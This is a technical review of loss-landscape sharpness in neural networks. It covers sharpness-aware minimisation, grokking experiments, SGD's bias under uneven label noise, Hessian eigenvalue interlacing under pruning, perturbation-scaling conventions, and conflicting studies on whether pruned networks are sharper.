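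Wen, Li and Ma (2023) used theory and small experiments to question the link between flatness and generalisation in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They proved that the flattest solutions generalise for some two-layer ReLU networks and data. In other cases, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and training methods that reduce sharpness fail too. In a third group of cases, some of the flattest solutions also generalise badly, but these methods still find solutions that generalise well, so something besides low sharpness must account for their success.

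SAM is therefore good evidence that using the gradient from a nearby point with higher loss can improve training. It is weaker evidence that flatness causes the improvement, because the updates also change the size of the weights, how closely the network fits its data and possibly what it learns.

### Making networks sharp on purpose

If flatness is necessary for generalisation, preventing it should make generalisation worse. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) first studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to predict new ones correctly. This delay helps to separate changes that accompany memorisation from those that accompany generalisation.

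Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer for a million steps on half the possible sums in modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. Relative flatness, which they computed with the proxy that Opazo later criticised, stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply at about the time it began to generalise. Neural collapse, the tendency of examples from the same class to cluster in an inner layer, had already begun during memorisation. Timing alone cannot show whether flatness caused generalisation, resulted from it or shared a cause with it, so they also changed flatness directly.

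They pushed training towards sharper solutions by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness, which is higher for sharper solutions, from the training loss. A ResNet on CIFAR-10 still fitted nearly all its training photographs, but its validation accuracy was about 60%, compared with 78% in ordinary training. When they removed the penalty halfway through training, accuracy rose towards 78% and relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9. For a vision transformer on 100 classes from ImageNet, the penalty lowered accuracy from about 43% to 38%.

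A similar penalty against neural collapse left the CIFAR-10 accuracy unchanged, so adding a penalty does not always lower accuracy. This is more direct evidence for a causal role than a correlation between trained networks. But it does not show that flatness is necessary, because a penalty ten times weaker left relative flatness high and validation accuracy only slightly below 78%. Another run, with a tighter limit on the size of the last-layer weights, remained sharp and reached about 75%.

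The recovery does not isolate the effect of flatness either. When Han and colleagues removed the penalty, they also raised the learning rate to 0.1, added weight decay and stopped rescaling the last layer's inputs to length 1. They made these changes to help the network leave its sharp minimum, but the changes could have improved generalisation in other ways.

The penalty also strongly reduced the network's confidence. For inputs of length 1, the proxy reduces to ‖W‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²), where W holds the last layer's weights and p the predicted probabilities. Han and colleagues limited ‖W‖ to 50, and with ten classes 1 − ‖p‖² is at most 0.9, so the proxy can be at most 2,250. A measured value of 2,210 is within 2% of that. A network would produce this value if, for example, it gave the correct class a probability of 22% and each of the others about 9%. Han and colleagues softened the probabilities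 when computing the penalty, so the network's actual predictions may have been somewhat more confident. Even so, the penalty had pushed the network close to the least confident predictions that would still classify its training images correctly. The experiment cannot separate the effect of low confidence from the effect of sharpness.

Fan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in grokking. They trained a network with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, and its basin shrank steadily while test accuracy rose. The two findings need not conflict, because their result concerns perturbations of all the weights, while the other concerns the last layer's curvature, which falls as predictions become more confident. But together they mean that grokking cannot show that flatness is necessary in general. Relative flatness may still be necessary under the conditions that Petzka and colleagues'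 theory assumes.

Making networks flatter seems to help generalisation less than making them sharper hurts it. Han and colleagues report that methods for encouraging low relative flatness bring no substantial improvement. They suggest that this is because ordinary SGD already favours flat minima, which leaves little room for improvement.

### Whether SGD favours flat minima

Xu and colleagues argue that SGD has no general preference for flat minima. With a small learning rate η, SGD approximately minimises the training loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. Among solutions with the same training loss, it therefore favours those whose gradients vary least from batch to batch.

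Near a good fit with squared loss, the trace of the Hessian measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights, with every output counted equally. The variation in the gradient also depends on this sensitivity, but noisier outputs count for more. If one output's labels are much noisier than the others', SGD can reduce the total variation by making that output less sensitive and the others more sensitive, which may raise the trace.

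Xu and colleagues worked this out exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. Under the small-learning-rate approximation, SGD reaches the flattest solution only if the label noise is equal across all outputs. For a two-layer network that has to copy two independent inputs, their formula gives a trace about 2.3 times the lowest possible value when the noise has standard deviation 1 on one output and 10 on the other, and about 18 times when the second standard deviation is 100.

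They saw the same tendency in ordinary neural networks, including small transformers, where uneven label noise led to sharper solutions. In the linear case, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped sharpness from increasing, as one would expect if the noise between batches caused the increase. They suggest that uneven noise may contribute to sharpening in language models, because some words are much easier to predict than others.

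This is consistent with the earlier result that SGD cannot remain stable above a certain trace. That limit rules out only the sharpest minima, and in Xu and colleagues' model SGD does not always converge to the flattest of the rest. The common explanation that SGD generalises well because it tends to reach flat minima therefore needs an assumption about label noise. Their theory concerns which minimum training reaches and does not show whether the sharper one generalises worse.

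Zhou and colleagues tracked sharpness during the pre-training of language models with 93 and 170 million weights. They computed Hessian eigenvalues and plotted the loss along random lines. The largest eigenvalues were very high after the first update, then fell quickly. A high learning rate during this early period caused spikes in the loss, which explains why training usually starts with a low rate and raises it gradually. Critical sharpness also fell early in Kalra and colleagues' much larger model.

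Later on, the batch size had more influence. Zhou and colleagues trained models for 20,480 updates with batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. The models with small batches ended up flatter, in wider basins, but had higher validation losses than those with large batches. However, the models with the largest batches were trained on about 160 billion tokens, and those with the smallest on only 10 billion. For a given number of tokens, the small-batch models improved faster.

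Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified theory in which SGD tends to settle in basins where this quantity is low:

L(w\*) + (τ/2) × ln det(H)

The first term is the loss at the minimum, and the second grows with the determinant of the Hessian. The noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The valley and the round bowl from earlier have determinants of 100 and 3,600, so the second term is 1.79τ larger for the bowl. If the loss at the bowl's minimum is 0.01 lower, training favours the bowl when τ is below about 0.0056 and the flatter valley when τ is above that. Larger batches lower τ, which makes a lower loss matter more relative to a wide basin.

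Zhou and colleagues distinguish language-model pre-training, where the main aim is to keep reducing the training loss, from the usual flat-minima problem of choosing among networks that already fit all their data. They recommend starting with small batches and increasing the batch size late in training, when progress slows. Ending with batches of 7.8 million tokens gave almost the same validation loss as using that size throughout, and used about a quarter as much data.

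## How pruning alters the curvature measurement

Most comparisons so far were between networks of the same size. Pruning removes directions from the loss landscape, so it can change the measured curvature even if the surviving weights stay the same.

### Deleting rows and columns of the Hessian

If only the kept weights can move, the curvature comes from a smaller matrix, H_S, which is H without the rows and columns of the pruned weights. *Hessian-Aware Pruning and Optimal Neural Implant* (2021) splits H into this matrix, a block for the pruned weights, and cross blocks that link the two sets of weights.

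The top eigenvalue of H_S cannot be higher than that of H. The top eigenvalue of H is the largest value of vᵀHv over all directions v of length 1, and pruning leaves only the directions with zeros in the deleted positions. In the two-weight valley at 45 degrees to the axes, deleting either weight lowers the top eigenvalue from 100 to 50.5.

Cauchy's interlacing theorem covers the other eigenvalues too. If we list the N eigenvalues of H and the M eigenvalues of H_S in descending order, then for every j from 1 to M

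λ_j(H) ≥ λ_j(H_S) ≥ λ_(j+N−M)(H)

Fisk, in *A very short proof of Cauchy's interlace theorem*, proves this for one deleted row and column. Adding any number to the deleted diagonal entry leaves the matrix symmetric, so its eigenvalues stay real, and a known theorem about polynomials then forces the two sets of eigenvalues to interlace. Repeating the step covers any number of deletions. *Unitarily invariant norms* (2026) gives a numerical example:

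| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Five rows and columns | 9.58, 8.13, 2.84, −3.81, −6.75 | 10 |
| Without the last row and column | 8.89, 7.76, 2.68, −4.32 | 15 |

The top eigenvalue falls, as it must, but the trace rises because the deleted diagonal entry is −5. At an exact minimum no diagonal entry is negative, so pruning cannot raise the trace, but trained networks are seldom at an exact minimum. On one batch of data, *Linear Mode Connectivity in Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) finds diagonal entries between −1.8 and 1.3 in a dense network, with an average of 0.0048. Since the average is positive, deleting a large random set of weights would still lower the trace, roughly in proportion to the sparsity.

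The lowest eigenvalue can only rise or stay the same. In the example, it rises from −6.75 to −4.32. A pruned network can therefore be at a minimum with respect to its remaining weights while being at a saddle of the full landscape.

The drop in the top eigenvalue depends on which weights the top eigenvector involves. If H has no negative eigenvalues and a share p of the top eigenvector's squared length lies on the surviving weights, the top eigenvalue of H_S is at least p times that of H. For example, if p is one half, the top eigenvalue falls by at most half.

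If a pruned network has a higher top eigenvalue than the dense one, either the Hessian is different at the network's new position in weight space, often because the surviving weights have grown, or the measurement has changed. Deleting rows and columns from the Hessian cannot raise its top eigenvalue.

### A network with ten units

A small example shows these effects separately. Take ten hidden units with two weights each and the output

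a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₀b₁₀

The target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If all 20 weights are 1/√10, or about 0.316, each unit contributes 0.1 and the loss is zero. The curvature along each weight is its partner squared, or 0.1, so the trace of the Hessian is 2. The Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the top eigenvalue is also 2.

If we keep two units and delete the other eight, the dense Hessian restricted to the four remaining parameters has a trace of 0.4. Its top eigenvalue is also 0.4, which equals the lower limit because those parameters account for a fifth of the top eigenvector's squared length.

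Deletion also moves the network away from its minimum. The output drops to 0.2, and the Hessian gains an extra term, which is the error (−0.8) multiplied by the second derivatives of the output. The eigenvalues for the four remaining weights are now 0.8, 0.8, −0.4 and −0.8. The trace is still 0.4, but the top eigenvalue is twice that of the restricted dense Hessian, and the loss curves downwards in two directions. Curvature measured at this stage is that of a network that has not finished training.

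Retraining raises the output back to 1. The four weights start out equal and receive equal updates, so they all grow to 1/√2, or about 0.707. The curvature along each is then 0.5, and the trace is 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as before pruning.

| Average curvature | Dense | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 2 | 2 |
| Trace per surviving weight | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.2 | 1.0 |
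| Directions scaled to the dense network's weights | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The pruned network is as sharp as the dense one by two of these measures and five times as sharp by the other two. The trace per weight is higher only because the same trace is divided among four weights instead of 20.

Adaptive sharpness is the sum of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, which is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the dense network and 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 for the pruned one. This increase reflects a real difference in behaviour. If every weight has an independent error of 1%, the errors partly cancel in the output, but they cancel less with two units than with ten.

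In the last row, every direction has entries of typical size 0.316, the size of the dense network's weights, and both networks receive the same noise. Lange and Sprekeler did something similar for their two-dimensional plots, scaling two random directions to the filters of the trained dense network and reusing them at every level of pruning. They fitted their curvatures along unscaled Gaussian directions, so the plots and the curvatures measure slightly different things.

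### Whether to disturb the deleted weights

A random line through a pruned network can change only the surviving weights or change the deleted ones too. A line that changes only the surviving weights is w + ξ(m ⊙ η), where m is the mask. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, show that masked noise of standard deviation 1 raises the loss on average by half the trace of H_S, the Hessian restricted to the selected weights, plus higher-order terms. The curvature fitted in a narrow window therefore averages to the trace of H_S. Without the mask, it averages to the trace of the Hessian over all N weights, evaluated at the pruned network's position.

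In the ten-unit example, the masked and unmasked traces are both 2. Both weights of each deleted unit are zero, so a small change to just one of those weights doesn't affect the output. This is unusual when pruning removes individual weights. Suppose a third unit had lost a₃ but kept b₃ = 0.3. It would add nothing to the masked trace, but the deleted weight a₃ would add b₃² = 0.09 to the unmasked trace. In a large network, most deleted weights connect units that are still active, so many of them can add to the unmasked trace in the same way.

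Interlacing also applies here, because the masked Hessian is the unmasked Hessian with some rows and columns removed. For the same pruned network, the masked Hessian's top eigenvalue is therefore never higher than the unmasked Hessian's.

In a wide window, the mask matters even in the ten-unit example. Along an unscaled Gaussian line, the loss has a quartic term that averages half the number of disturbed units. With a window from −1 to 1, the average fitted curvature is

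2 × (1 + (6/7) × 5) = 10.6 for the dense network

2 × (1 + (6/7) × 1) = 3.7 for the pruned network with a mask

Without the mask, the pruned network also gives 10.6. The masked fit makes the pruned network look almost three times as flat as the dense one, although both have a trace of 2.

Masked noise suits testing how well a pruned network tolerates errors in its own weights, or whether a learning rate is stable while the mask is in place. Unmasked noise suits testing whether training the dense network could easily have found the pruned solution. Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) take this second view in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* when they describe pruned solutions as having a very small volume in the original space. One approximation they discuss measures inverse volume by adding the logarithms of the largest positive eigenvalues. By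 interlacing, this sum cannot fall when the same solution is viewed in a larger space, so the choice of space accounts for part of any contrast.

The software can also change whether the noise affects the deleted weights, without anyone noticing. Lange and Sprekeler's formula adds the whole random direction to the trained weights, which would disturb the deleted weights too. But if a program multiplies the weights by the mask every time the network runs, it removes the noise from the deleted weights. Lange and Sprekeler do not specify whether their program did this.

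### The size of the perturbation

Even with a mask, "the same amount of noise" can mean several things. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, study this for SAM during pruning. They restrict the uphill step to the surviving weights and average its size over all the original weights, counting the deleted ones as zero. With a fixed radius ρ, this average shrinks to about √(1 − s) of its unpruned value, where s is the sparsity. They therefore use a radius of ρ/√(1 − s), which is 3.2ρ at 90% sparsity.

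A fixed radius, however, already changes the surviving weights more, because fewer weights share the step. The table compares three conventions for random noise at 90% sparsity, with values given relative to the dense network. The last column assumes that the trace over the surviving weights stays the same.

| What stays fixed | Change to each survivor | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on each surviving weight | 1 | 1 |
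| Length of the whole displacement | 3.2 | 10 |
| Average change over all original weights | 10 | 100 |

The rise in loss differs by up to a factor of 100 between the conventions. Ueno and colleagues wanted to improve training, and the larger radius made little difference to that. Across four pruning methods and two levels of sparsity on ImageNet photographs, the larger radius changed accuracy on corrupted images by between −0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, often less than the variation between runs.

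The adaptive version from Ueno and colleagues also has to account for the size of the surviving weights. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, so noise proportional to weight size shrinks less than √(1 − s) implies. In practice, they leave out the correction for weight size.

### Filters that are mostly zero

Li and colleagues introduced filter normalisation, which scales the noise on each filter to the same length as the filter. In a sparse filter, the result depends on whether masking comes before or after this step.

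If ten of a filter's 100 weights survive pruning, each with a size of 0.3, the filter's length is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95. If we draw noise for all 100 weights and scale it to this length, a typical entry has a size of 0.095. Masking the noise afterwards leaves about 0.095 on each surviving weight, roughly a third of the weight's size. If we mask the noise before scaling it, the full length is spread over the ten survivors, and each receives noise of about 0.3, as large as the weight itself. The survivors' contribution to the average curvature is then ten times as high.

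If pruning has removed a whole filter, its length is zero and it receives no noise. Masking the noise before scaling it would mean dividing zero by zero for that filter, so the program needs a special rule for such cases. If the lengths come from the dense network instead, the deleted filter receives noise scaled to its original length unless a mask removes it.

Using the dense network's lengths also causes a problem with batch normalisation, where a shorter filter has higher curvature even if the outputs stay the same. Pruning shortens filters, and retraining may or may not lengthen them again. If directions are scaled to the dense filters, any remaining difference in length would appear as sharpness. Scaling them to the pruned network's own filters would correct for this. The fixed directions that left the ten-unit network's curvature unchanged can therefore distort the comparison in other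 networks.

### Whether large weights lie in steep directions

The fraction of the top eigenvalue that survives deletion also depends on how the mask is chosen. Fernandez and colleagues tested whether the steepest directions of the Hessian involve mainly large weights. They took the k largest weights and the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, then calculated

overlap = average share of each eigenvector's squared length that lies on the k weights

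For randomly chosen weights, the expected overlap is k/N. They could calculate the overlap exactly for a digit classifier with 7,030 weights. It was highest soon after the start of training and then fell, but stayed well above chance. For three larger networks, they estimated the eigenvectors from products of the Hessian with random vectors. The overlap was above chance in all three, and in ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million weights, it was more than 1,000 times the chance level for some small values of k.

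This suggests that magnitude pruning preserves more of the steep directions than random pruning. The restricted top eigenvalue would then fall less under magnitude pruning, and the network would start retraining with more of the dense network's steepness. The average curvature per surviving weight could also rise even if those weights did not change. If all the curvature lay on the largest tenth of the weights, deleting the rest would leave the trace unchanged and multiply the average by ten.

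But the size of the effect is uncertain. For k = 100 in ResNet-18, the chance level is 0.00086%, so even 1,000 times that is under 1%. Fernandez and colleagues used at most 1,500 weights and eigenvectors, while pruning to 90% sparsity would keep about 1.2 million weights. A random mask of that size captures 10% of each eigenvector on average. A mask of the 1.2 million largest-magnitude weights includes the smaller magnitude masks from the experiment, so it captures at least as much as those do, but Fernandez and colleagues did not measure how much more.

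They also did no pruning, and they last measured ResNet-18 at 17% accuracy, before it had completed one pass through the training data. Its weights and steep directions may be arranged differently after full training.

The trace may behave differently from the steepest directions. For the 7,030-weight network, Fernandez and colleagues also calculated the largest weights' share of the trace, using an approximation of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues. This share was larger than expected by chance for most values of k, but smaller for the lowest values, and the excess shrank sharply during training. So magnitude pruning could preserve some of the steepest directions and still remove much of the trace.

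In other networks, small weights lie in steep directions. In the two-weight network with weights (10, 0.1), the curvature is 0.01 along the large weight and 100 along the small one. Magnitude pruning would delete the small weight first and set the output to zero. Li, Sattar and colleagues (2020) report the same pattern in *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning*. In two-layer ReLU networks with unevenly scaled starting weights, some weights became more important as they became smaller, and magnitude pruning failed badly.

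They show that the scale of the inputs has a similar effect in linear models. Recording an input in millimetres instead of metres makes its values 1,000 times as large. With enough data to determine the weights, the input's weight becomes 1,000 times smaller and the curvature along that weight a million times higher, but the predictions stay the same. The overlap that Fernandez and colleagues found is therefore specific to the networks they trained, not a general rule about large weights.

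### What a study needs to report

A claim that pruning makes a network sharper or flatter is hard to compare with other results unless the study states the following:

1. The measure and what it counts. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Sparse Neural Networks*, the average diagonal entry of the Hessian falls from 0.0048 to 0.0035 at 90% sparsity with iterative pruning. If the average covers only the surviving weights, the trace fell by 93%, but if it includes the deleted ones, it fell by only 27%.

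2. The variables. *S2AP* (2025) measures sharpness with respect to scores that determine which weights to keep, so its eigenvalues are not comparable with those for the weights themselves.

3. The stage of training. The study should specify whether it measured the network before or after retraining, which earlier values it reset the weights to, and how long each network trained. *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) finds that the top eigenvalue increases with the length of training for every method it tests. Extra training for the pruned network could therefore look like an effect of sparsity.

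4. The mask. This includes the sparsity, how it varies between layers, and which parameters it covers. Ueno and colleagues, for example, leave biases and batch-normalisation parameters out of both the pruning and the sparsity figure.

5. The perturbation. The study should give its size, say whether it includes deleted weights and explain any scaling. If it scales directions to filters, it should say whether the filters come from the dense or the pruned network and whether masking comes first. For a fitted parabola it should also give the window.

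6. The data. The dense and pruned networks should use the same examples, and the study should say whether it measures training or test loss. *Weight Concentration Regularization for Improving Pruning Robustness Under High Sparsity* (2025) specifies batches of 1,024 examples and 20 steps of power iteration for its top eigenvalues. Batch size matters because the average of the top eigenvalues from separate batches is at least as high as the top eigenvalue for all the data, and usually higher. The trace has no such bias.

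7. The number and size of the surviving weights in each layer, before and after retraining. In the ten-unit example, a reader who knows that the trace is 2 and that four weights of 0.707 survive can work out the pruned network's trace per weight and adaptive sharpness. In a real network, where the weights in a layer differ in size and curvature, these figures allow only a rough conversion, so it is better to report a scaled and an unscaled measure together.

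## Whether pruned networks are sharper

Pruning removes directions in which the loss can curve, but retraining moves the remaining weights and often enlarges them. Lange and Sprekeler used random lines to measure the combined effect on curvature. They applied iterative magnitude pruning to small convolutional networks for handwritten digits, removing 20% of the surviving weights per round and resetting the rest to their original values. By the twentieth run, only about 1.4% of the weights remained. After each run, they fitted a parabola to the test loss along these lines, and they repeated the whole procedure five times.

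The fitted curvature rose rapidly as networks trained with gradient descent became sparser. It rose more slowly in networks trained with an evolution strategy, which uses random trials instead of computing gradients.

The window from −1 to 1 is much too wide for these curvatures to estimate the trace of the Hessian. The directions were also unscaled, and the noise may or may not have changed the deleted weights.

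The lack of scaling and the uncertainty about the mask do not readily explain the rise, though they make its size harder to trust than its direction. If Lange and Sprekeler's program masked the noise, fewer weights would have moved in the sparser networks, which tends to lower the fitted curvature. If it did not, every network received the same amount of noise, and that noise would have dominated the loss near the ends of the window. In the ten-unit example, doubling the trace would then raise the fitted curvature only from 10.6 to 12.6. The two-dimensional plots, for which they scaled the directions to the dense network's filters, also show the gradient-descent networks becoming sharper.

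Weight size may be part of the cause. Lange and Sprekeler found that the gradient-descent networks had larger weights than the evolved ones. In a network with several layers, noise in one layer passes through the weights of the others, so larger weights magnify its effect on the output.

### Why evolved networks are flatter

An evolution strategy tries out many noisy copies of the current weights, w + σε, where ε is Gaussian noise, and moves w towards the copies with the lowest loss. In the simplest version, the average move follows the gradient of the loss averaged over the noise:

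J(w) = E[L(w + σε)]

The gradient of J equals E[L(w + σε)ε]/σ, so the method needs only loss values. By the noise identity,

J(w) ≈ L(w) + ½σ² × trace(H)

An evolution strategy therefore lowers the trace of the Hessian as well as the loss. In a pruned network, the strategy adds noise only to the remaining weights, so the relevant trace is the Hessian's trace over those weights.

For the two-weight network with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the average works out exactly:

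J(w) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + ½σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + ½σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, J is 0.010 at (1, 1) and 0.500 at (10, 0.1), although the ordinary loss is zero at both. Gradient descent would stay at (10, 0.1), because the gradient there is zero. An evolution strategy would drift along the valley towards (1, 1), where the trace is 2, compared with 100 at (10, 0.1).

This is a plausible explanation for the flatter networks, but Lange and Sprekeler did not test it. Varying σ would be one way to test it, since reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 would make the pull towards a low trace a hundred times weaker. Many evolution strategies also rank the copies or discard the worst of them, so they follow J only approximately. The evolved networks have smaller weights too, which could lower the fitted curvature regardless of why the weights are small.

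Some evolution strategies learn a separate noise level σᵢ for each weight. A large σᵢ suggests that the weight can vary without much harm, so Lange and Sprekeler tried removing the weights with the smallest |wᵢ|/σᵢ instead of the smallest |wᵢ|. At a minimum, deleting a weight raises the loss by wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ/2, to second order. If σᵢ² settles at a value proportional to 1/Hᵢᵢ, the square of |wᵢ|/σᵢ is proportional to this rise. At (10, 0.1), both weights have a wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ of 1, but magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one first. On most tasks, the new rule gave networks that still trained well at higher sparsity.

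### Curvature at increasing sparsity

Other experiments do not show a steady rise. In *Special solutions with small volume exist* (ICLR 2026), Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues examine the geometry of the solutions from successive rounds of iterative magnitude pruning. They pruned ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for ten rounds, each time resetting the surviving weights to their values at training step 2,000.

Saleem and colleagues added up the logarithms of the 100 largest positive eigenvalues of the Hessian. If these are natural logarithms, dividing the sum by 100 and taking the exponential gives the geometric mean, which is a typical value for these eigenvalues. The last column of the table describes the same pruned networks when the Hessian also includes the weights deleted in the latest round, which stay at zero.

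| Sparsity | Typical eigenvalue, surviving weights only | With the latest deletions restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | – |
| 20% | 59 | 65 |
| 36% | 54 | 64 |
| 67% | 42 | 50 |
| 83% | 46 | 54 |
| 89% | 60 | 72 |

Measured over only the surviving weights, the networks became flatter up to 67% sparsity and then sharper, but at 89% they were still slightly flatter than the dense network. Including the deleted weights changes the ranking. At 20% sparsity, the typical eigenvalue is 59 without them and 65 with them, compared with 64 for the dense network.

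Saleem and colleagues conclude that pruning exposes solutions that generalise well despite their small volume in the original space. They measured only the first pruned network in the original space, where it was barely sharper than the dense one. By interlacing, restoring more weights can only raise the largest eigenvalues, so the last network's typical eigenvalue in the full space must be at least 72, compared with 64 for the dense network. At 67% sparsity the same reasoning gives a lower limit of 50, which is too low to show whether that network is sharper than the dense one.

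The data also separate the effects of deletion and retraining. In the last round, the typical eigenvalue was 52 before deletion, 192 just after it and 60 after retraining. Removing rows and columns from a fixed Hessian cannot raise its largest eigenvalues, so the jump to 192 must have come from the Hessian changing as the network moved away from its old minimum.

Sakamoto and Sato (2022), in *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective*, compared networks at 90% and 95% sparsity. They used magnitude pruning with a small learning rate, reset the weights to their starting values and averaged the trace over three networks:

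| Network and data | Trace at 90% | Trace at 95% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 10 classes | 1,556 | 1,786 | +15% |
| ResNet-20, 100 classes | 4,010 | 6,340 | +58% |
| VGG16, 10 classes | 107 | 171 | +60% |
| VGG16, 100 classes | 231 | 411 | +78% |

Half as many weights remain at 95% sparsity as at 90%, so the trace per surviving weight rose by a factor of 2.3 to 3.6. This fits the later part of Saleem and colleagues' curve, where the networks became sharper again. But Sakamoto and Sato did not report the trace of the dense networks, so their table does not show whether the pruned networks were sharper than the dense ones.

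The absolute values disagree as well. A typical eigenvalue of 60 implies that the 100 largest add up to at least 6,000, but Sakamoto and Sato report a total trace of 1,556 for ResNet-20 at about the same sparsity. Different training settings, different batches for the Hessian or large negative eigenvalues could explain the gap, but combining the two sets of numbers would be unwise.

*Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* reports that the top Hessian eigenvalue falls as sparsity rises. It compares three ways of training sparse versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One gradually removes small weights, another repeatedly replaces some connections with new ones, and the third, AC/DC, alternates between training all the weights and training only a sparse subset. All three gave a lower top eigenvalue than dense training, with the Hessian computed over only the nonzero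 weights.

Training length complicates the comparison, because longer training raises the top eigenvalue and sparse networks learn more slowly. In a related experiment, a 95% sparse network had about the same training loss after 100 passes through the data as a dense network after 24. At equal training length, the sparse networks may therefore look flat partly because they are less far along in training.

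It is less obvious why a worse fit should go with lower curvature, since confident predictions usually flatten the loss. But these networks were trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class at about 0.9 instead of 1. At a probability p of 0.9, p(1 − p) is 0.09, compared with 0.001 at 0.999. Label smoothing therefore doesn't push the dense network toward the extreme confidence that would flatten its loss. This may explain part of the difference from studies with ordinary labels, though no experiment has isolated this effect.

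In *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, McDermott and Parhi (2025) measured the curvature along each weight (the diagonal of the Hessian) for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Their table also includes pruning masks from "distilled" data, a few synthetic images per class designed to train a network much as the full dataset would. Once the mask was fixed, all the networks trained on real photographs.

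| Mask from | Sparsity | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0% | 0.0048 | 0.035 | −1.8, 1.3 |
| Real data | 60% | 0.0051 | 0.056 | −3.1, 4.5 |
| Real data | 90% | 0.0035 | 0.059 | −6.3, 6.1 |
| Distilled data | 60% | 0.0047 | 0.029 | −1.0, 2.1 |
| Distilled data | 90% | 0.0037 | 0.035 | −2.3, 1.7 |

With ordinary pruning, the mean curvature rose slightly at 60% sparsity and fell at 90%, while the extreme values grew at both levels. McDermott and Parhi describe the 60% sparse network as sharper than the dense one. Measured by the trace, this is true only if the mean includes the deleted weights, in which case the trace rose by 6%. If the mean covers only the remaining weights, the trace fell by 57%.

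The rise in the highest entry from 1.3 to 6.1 is easier to interpret, because deletion alone could not have caused it. Unless the difference comes from the choice of batch, some surviving weights ended up in steeper positions after retraining. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Sparse Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the work, suggests that the landscape may be smoother at high sparsity simply because it has fewer dimensions.

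In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets*, Bain (2021) also found that networks became flatter with pruning, judging by eye from two-dimensional plots. He pruned LeNet-5, a small image classifier, by removing 10% of the remaining weights per round until about 3% were left. The plots show the loss on 250 test images along filter-normalised directions.

Filter normalisation could have caused some of this flattening. If the noise is not masked before it is scaled, the remaining weights in a heavily pruned filter move by much less than their own size. For example, if three of 100 equal weights remain, they move by about a sixth of their size. Bain does not say whether he masked the noise before scaling it.

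### Networks with the same sparsity

Two networks of equal sparsity can also differ in curvature depending on how they were pruned and trained, and the number of weights cannot explain this difference.

Tartaglione, Bragagnolo and Grangetto (2020), in *Pruning artificial neural networks*, pruned a version of LeNet-5 for handwritten digits to 99.57% sparsity. Their gradual method removes weights during training if they have little effect on the loss. Their one-shot approach keeps the resulting mask, resets the surviving weights to their original values and trains them again. The gradually pruned network had higher values for the five largest eigenvalues and generalised slightly better than the one-shot network.

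The gradually pruned network also had the lower training loss, so less confident predictions probably do not explain its greater sharpness. The pruning rule may have contributed, because it removes weights that hardly affect the loss at the current solution and keeps the more sensitive ones. After the reset, the network can settle at a different solution, where those remaining weights may be less sensitive. Tartaglione and colleagues made no comparison with the dense network, so their result does not show that pruning itself increases sharpness.

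Saleem and colleagues found the opposite for gradual and one-shot pruning. At 89% sparsity, their one-shot network had larger eigenvalues and lower accuracy than the iteratively pruned one. But they chose its mask by pruning the dense network in one step, whereas Tartaglione and colleagues used the gradual mask for both networks. A network with the iterative mask but new random starting weights was also sharper than the one with rewound weights.

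The learning rate matters too. Sakamoto and Sato trained their small residual network at rates of 0.01 and 0.1, then plotted the training loss along the steepest direction, moving only the weights that survived pruning. The minimum was sharper at the smaller rate, as the stability limit for plain gradient descent would suggest. That limit allows a top eigenvalue of up to 200 at a rate of 0.01 but only 20 at 0.1.

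Magnitude pruning with a reset to the starting weights needs a small learning rate to find winning tickets, and the small rate leads to a sharper minimum than a large one. Sakamoto and Sato asked whether this sharpness is essential to winning tickets. When they used SAM with the small rate, the minimum became about as flat as with the large rate and test accuracy rose, so sharpness does not seem to be essential.

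The distance from the starting weights may matter more than sharpness. With the large learning rate, a penalty on that distance restored most of the accuracy that the sparse networks had lost relative to the dense one, while an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights did not. Winning tickets found with a small learning rate may therefore be sharp because of how they were trained but succeed for another reason.

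In McDermott and Parhi's experiments, the diagonal entries at 60% sparsity varied about half as much with masks from distilled data as with ordinary masks. Networks trained twice with the data in different orders also ended up in the same basin with the distilled masks, but not with the ordinary ones. McDermott and Parhi suspect that ordinary pruning keeps weights that capture unusual training examples, and that these weights make the landscape sharper.

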